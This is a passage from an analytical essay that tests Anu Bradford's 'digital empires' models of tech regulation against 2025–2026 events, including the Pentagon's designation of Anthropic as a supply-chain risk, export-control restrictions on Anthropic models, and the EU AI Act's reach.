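The appeals court also rejected Anthropic's free speech claim. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought a company that openly enforces the limits in its contracts is not the kind of danger the law was written for, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic asked the court on October 13 to rehear the case, and by November 20 the court had not decided whether to do so. Morse (2026) wrote that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

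Under the market-driven model, companies set their own limits on how people use their technology. Here the government punished a company for doing so by branding it a security risk and making contractors stop using its products on military work. A supporter of Bradford's model could call this a dispute between a customer and a supplier, with national security as the reason. The Pentagon can certainly decline to buy a product whose terms it dislikes, but these measures went further than that.

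### From voluntary review to a shutdown

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency were to decide which models qualify, using a classified test of the models' hacking ability, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The order did not require developers to take part or to get a licence.

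Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the executive order on May 21. He reportedly held back after calls from technology leaders and his former AI adviser David Sacks (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). An earlier proposal would have given the government 90 days. So far, this is what Bradford would predict, since the government saw a risk, the industry objected, and the result was voluntary.

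Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company shut off both models for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The legal basis was export control. Under a principle called deemed export, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as sending it abroad. A speaker on ChinaTalk said that the Biden administration had generally exempted new technologies from this principle to spare American businesses, and that it was unclear how the principle applied to access over the internet.

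The department lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the restrictions, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. Altman complained that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal".

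The reviews became less voluntary after June than they were when Trump signed the order, because a developer that declines one now knows that the Commerce Department can take a model off the market with a letter. Congress never voted on such a power over new models, and officials have published no standard for developers to meet.

Kerry (2026), a former acting commerce secretary, sees no model behind the administration's AI policy. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, he describes "haphazard lurches" within weeks from opposing all AI regulation to voluntary review to a shutdown. The sequence was erratic, as he says, but the reversals were less random than he suggests. Trump weakened the review order after industry leaders called him, and he let Nvidia sell its chips after Huang lobbied him. Even the June directive lasted only 18 days. Pressure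 from companies has repeatedly moved the government back towards restraint, and Bradford's account of lobbying and the race with China explains why. The interventions that have lasted are the chip controls on China and the Pentagon's ban on Claude.

### An exception that covers the leading products

Bradford's model fits the record best on protecting ordinary users. Congress has passed no general law on what AI companies owe the public, and the federal government still leaves most safety decisions to the companies. Her picture of a state with a trivial role does not fit, since the government now owns part of Intel and decides which foreigners may buy advanced chips. The record also only weakly supports her emphasis on free speech.

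Bradford's exception for national security caused few problems for her model when it covered only a few products, such as foreign network equipment. The most advanced AI models are general-purpose, so the same system can help a student with an essay and help a hacker break into a bank. If officials treat every such AI model as a security matter, the exception will cover the industry's most important products, and Bradford's "market-driven" label will apply only to the products the government chooses to leave alone.

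## Bradford's case that the United States would and should move towards Europe

When Bradford published *Digital Empires* in 2023, she also expected American policy to change, but in Europe's direction. In an essay drawn from the book, she argued that the American model was losing its appeal abroad and at home. Democracies that abandoned it would adopt the core of the European model, and authoritarian governments would follow China. The important contest would then be between European and Chinese rules, rather than the commonly described one between an American internet and a Chinese one. The United States would have to join forces with the EU or accept China's growing influence.

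Bradford was more careful about what Americans would do. She called it "plausible" that the United States would move closer to the EU through legislation "in the coming years", but she also said it might not, because belief in markets runs deep, companies lobby relentlessly, and Congress is dysfunctional and afraid of weakening the country against China. If Congress failed to act, the United States might keep its model while the rest of the world moved away from it. Because she allowed for both outcomes, her reasons are easier to test than her forecast.

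Huq points out that convergence on the European model could mean either that governments copy particular EU laws or that they regulate technology companies more heavily in their own way. A strict American law on chatbots that was not based on EU law would be convergence only in the second, weaker sense.

### Three reasons to expect American AI rules

In her June 2023 essay on AI, Bradford gave three reasons why the United States might start to regulate the technology. One was that Sam Altman and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had joined lawmakers and much of the public in supporting regulation, which she thought made inaction harder to defend. Surveys also suggested public demand for regulation. In 2020, 72% of American adults said that social media companies had too much power and influence in politics. But Bradford also reports that the left worries about hate speech and disinformation,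 while the right accuses the companies of liberal bias in what they remove. A law that satisfied one side would probably anger the other, so the 72% did not amount to a majority for any particular rule.

Huq doubts that distrust leads to regulation. Facebook and Google were not losing market share abroad. In May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators published an AI roadmap that called for at least $32 billion a year for non-defence innovation. Much of that money would go to the companies that had supposedly lost the government's trust.

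Bradford also thought Washington would rather write rules jointly with the EU than let European rules reach the American market through the Brussels Effect. This assumes that a government facing foreign rules it dislikes will negotiate, but such a government can also retaliate, as the second Trump administration has threatened to do.

Finally, Bradford expected shared concern about Chinese surveillance and censorship to bring the United States and the EU together. President Biden often described the world as a contest between democracy and autocracy, and in April 2022 his government announced a Declaration for the Future of the Internet with 60 other countries. But Bradford also cites rivalry with China to explain why Congress hesitates to regulate. Fear of China can push Washington towards other democracies or towards unrestrained development, so it is not enough on its own to predict either.

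### Would regulation cost America its lead?

Bradford both predicts and recommends an American move towards the European model. She considers the American model too permissive and the Chinese one too oppressive, so she finds the European model the most attractive. Few American politicians would accept her advice if it meant losing the country's lead in technology, so her recommendation depends on showing that the move would not end that lead.

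European companies account for less than 4% of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, and American companies for 73%. In *The False Choice*, Bradford argues that strict regulation cannot be the main cause of this gap, because Europe hardly regulated the digital economy before 2010. Its 2000 law on online services closely resembled Section 230, and its 1995 privacy law was weaker than the GDPR. Google started in 1998 and Facebook in 2004, but no comparable company emerged in Europe under those permissive rules.

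She credits American success to four other advantages. The most obvious is a single large market. An American start-up can sell to the whole country in one language, while a European one faces 24 official languages and 27 national legal systems. In 2015, cross-border sales made up only 4% of the digital services that people in the EU consumed.

American companies also have access to more capital. Pension funds and university endowments invest heavily in American venture capital, while European rules largely keep pension funds out of such risky assets. European start-ups can often raise their initial funding at home, but they fall further behind American rivals in the later rounds that pay for growth.

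Bankruptcy law affects who is willing to start a company. Founders often use their own savings and credit, so a failed business can ruin them personally. American law releases them from their debts sooner and lets them keep more of what they own. Bradford cites an OECD study that found the personal cost of failure among the lowest in the United States and among the highest in the Czech Republic, Sweden and Portugal. Sweden fits this argument poorly, because it produced Spotify, one of the few European technology companies well known outside Europe.

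The last advantage is immigration. In 2018 the National Foundation for American Policy found that 55% of America's billion-dollar start-ups had an immigrant founder. The EU has a visa for skilled workers, the Blue Card, but high salary thresholds and differences between countries have limited its use.

Bradford admits that it is hard to measure how much each of these contributes. She defends the GDPR partly because companies in the single market would otherwise face 27 different privacy laws. By the same logic, a start-up should prefer one federal AI law to fifty state laws, which is an argument Republicans make for preemption. But the EU adopted a strict law for all its members, while the ban that Republicans proposed in May 2025 would have blocked state rules without replacing them.

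### The costs she concedes

European rules still have drawbacks. By May 2018, Fortune 500 companies had reportedly spent about $7.8 billion to comply with the GDPR. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues found that many apps left Google's app store after the law took effect, and they concluded that it had substantially reduced innovation. Bradford replies that some of those apps may have been mere copies. But she accepts that the burden falls hardest on small companies, including AI start-ups that have few customers of their own and must get data from others. A law aimed at the largest companies may therefore protect them from smaller competitors.

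The Draghi report, an influential review of European competitiveness, also lists onerous regulation among the obstacles to innovation. Vice President JD Vance went further in early 2025. He told the EU that it was "late to the race" in AI because of its digital rules, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?*

Bradford argues that regulation can also encourage innovation. She draws on the economist Michael Porter, who argued that strict rules push companies to redesign their products, and that the gains can exceed the cost of complying. Her example is Apple, which began asking iPhone users in April 2021 whether they wanted apps to track them. Apple's advertising revenue rose sharply, while Meta said the change would cost it billions of dollars a year. The example shows that privacy can be profitable, but it is weak evidence that regulation encourages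 innovation. Apple acted largely for business reasons, as Bradford acknowledges, and part of its gain came at Meta's expense.

*The False Choice* is convincing about why Europe has no Google. It is less convincing about AI, where the argument from timing no longer works because the GDPR had applied for more than four years when OpenAI released ChatGPT. But Bradford needs to prove less about the United States, because a federal privacy law would leave the country's capital markets open and its bankruptcy code unchanged. The law would impose compliance costs, which Congress could reduce for small companies, so the choice is how much to pay for which protections. This conclusion is more modest than her title suggests, but it is enough to support her recommendation.

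### Ideas or interests

Even a sound recommendation may have little effect on what governments do. Huq thinks Bradford overstates the influence of ideas, and he finds the terms "market-driven" and "rights-driven" too elastic to explain much about why governments act. For instance, the European Central Bank has used its power as a lender of last resort to force market reforms on indebted countries, which is hard to reconcile with a European project of correcting imbalances of power.

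He makes a partial exception for China. The political scientist Minxin Pei traces Chinese surveillance through the Leninist party-state to baojia, an imperial system that combined census-taking, tax collection and policing. Digital tools fitted into institutions that already existed to control people. But even in China, the legal scholar Mark Jia finds, the government passed its privacy law in response to public anger about data abuse, much as an elected government might respond to voters.

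Huq attributes the conflict between the United States and China to the leverage each has over the other. The United States controls key points in the world's communications networks, and China can obtain large amounts of American data. When one country exploits its advantage, the other resists. He therefore expects governments to agree only on less important questions, which presumably exclude advanced chips and the most capable AI models.

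Some of Bradford's own evidence fits this view. In January 2018 *Le Monde* reported that servers in the African Union's headquarters, which China had built and Huawei had largely equipped, had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. China denied it. Malaysia's former prime minister Mahathir Mohamad dismissed American warnings about Huawei by asking, "What is there to spy on in Malaysia?" Bradford explains that many governments cannot afford other networks, and that authoritarian ones also want the surveillance tools. A government can buy Huawei's equipment for these reasons without sharing China's ideas about regulation.

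Interests also partly explain Europe's behaviour. Most of the burden of the EU's rules fell on American companies. European governments now hope that France's Mistral AI can compete with American and Chinese developers, and their enthusiasm for regulation has weakened over the same period. Ideas may still explain why the EU chose to protect privacy and dignity, but interests better explain how much it will give up to protect them.

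### The Brussels Effect in AI

Bradford hopes that European rules will reach Americans even if Congress does not act. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, restricts facial recognition for surveillance and limits the use of potentially biased AI in hiring and credit decisions. In 2023 Bradford argued that developers who train on European data would have to follow the Act even outside Europe, or retrain their systems without that data.

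In August 2025 Bradford could point to some early support. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were signing the EU's code of practice for AI, according to her essay in The Salt Lake Tribune. Meta, however, accused the EU of overreach and asked the Trump administration for help.

But a company can sign a European code without applying it worldwide. Huq notes that online services can now easily tell where their users are, and that many companies already sell different products in places with unusual rules, such as China. Cohen's evidence about privacy settings supports the same conclusion. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung, whose 2022 report Huq cites, thought companies might apply parts of the AI Act globally but found it hard to judge whether other governments would copy it.

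How far an EU rule's effects spread depends largely on what it covers. Rules on how developers train or test a model may benefit users everywhere, because building a second model for one region is expensive. But rules on how customers use the model can have no effect outside the EU. A company can refuse to sell facial recognition to the police in Berlin and still sell it in Dubai. Protections against surveillance and discrimination, which are central to the rights-driven model, are among the least likely to reach Americans this way.

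Other governments have copied some of the Act. Colorado's 2024 law, like the Act, sorts AI systems by risk. South Korea passed its own version, and in August 2025 Bradford listed Australia, Brazil, Canada and India as working on AI laws. Drafts are weaker evidence than laws, and Canada's bill, which parliament had been considering since 2022, was still in committee when Huq wrote his review. He adds that Singapore published a framework for governing AI in 2019, two years before the EU proposed its Act. Singapore's framework was voluntary, so the Act can still be called the first comprehensive binding law, but Singapore's example shows that not every country outside Europe was waiting for the EU to act.

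### After Trump's return

Leblond, who reviewed *Digital Empires* for the *World Trade Review* in 2024, asked what would happen if Trump returned to the White House. After he did, two of Bradford's three reasons soon looked wrong. His administration did not want joint rules with Europe, and it treated competition with China as grounds for fewer rules at home. Vance called the AI Act "excessive". Public demand for regulation survived, but it produced laws mainly in the states. The trade agreements that Cohen describes are another reason to expect the federal government's resistance to last.

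Bradford adjusted her argument in the August 2025 essay, where she described American deregulation as increasingly the exception among the world's biggest democracies. Her argument now relied on Europe to restrain American companies from outside. The EU had recently made a trade deal with Washington without conceding anything on technology regulation, and she thought giving in on it would make the EU look weak. The Salt Lake Tribune printed the essay under a headline suggesting that something might still stop Trump.

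By March 2026 Bradford was much less confident. In the interview *Navigating Tech Sovereignty in a Fractured World* (Capgemini Research Institute, 2026), she said that the "high-water mark" of Europe's regulatory leadership had passed. The European Commission had proposed a "Digital Omnibus" to simplify its digital rules and rethink parts of the AI Act and the GDPR. Some changes would only postpone obligations, for example by allowing more time to finalise standards for high-risk AI. Others could go further, including ideas about letting companies use personal data to train language models.

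Bradford, who advises European leaders on technology sovereignty, opposed reopening the Act so soon because she thought it would damage the EU's credibility and create uncertainty for companies that were already adjusting. She repeated that Europe should fix its capital markets, bankruptcy laws and immigration policy instead. She blamed the retreat partly on a growing European belief that regulation harms competitiveness, which she had tried to refute in *The False Choice*. That belief had gained ground among the governments most sympathetic to her.

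In 2023 Bradford had expected the United States to move towards Europe, but in the interview she described Europe as "inching toward the US stance" on regulation. She also described all three powers as converging towards China's level of state intervention. American subsidies, export controls and share purchases sometimes made Washington look "more Beijing than Beijing". She still saw real differences, since the United States remained reluctant to regulate privacy, AI or social media. But she no longer described events mainly as the contest between European and Chinese rules that she had predicted.

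She also revised her account of the Brussels Effect. Companies used to follow the strictest rules everywhere because this was simpler, but she told the Capgemini Research Institute that they might now be punished elsewhere for doing so. A platform that removes hate speech to comply with European law may cause a political backlash in the United States. If the US government penalises companies for following European rules at home, they have more reason to make separate versions of a product.

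The American half of Bradford's forecast may still come true. Democrats won Congress in November 2026, so from January 2027 they will decide which AI bills come to a vote.

Any such bill would still need Trump's signature, or enough votes to override his veto. It might also borrow little from Europe. A law built around the protections for children that Senator Blackburn demanded in 2025 could regulate AI more heavily without following the EU's priorities.
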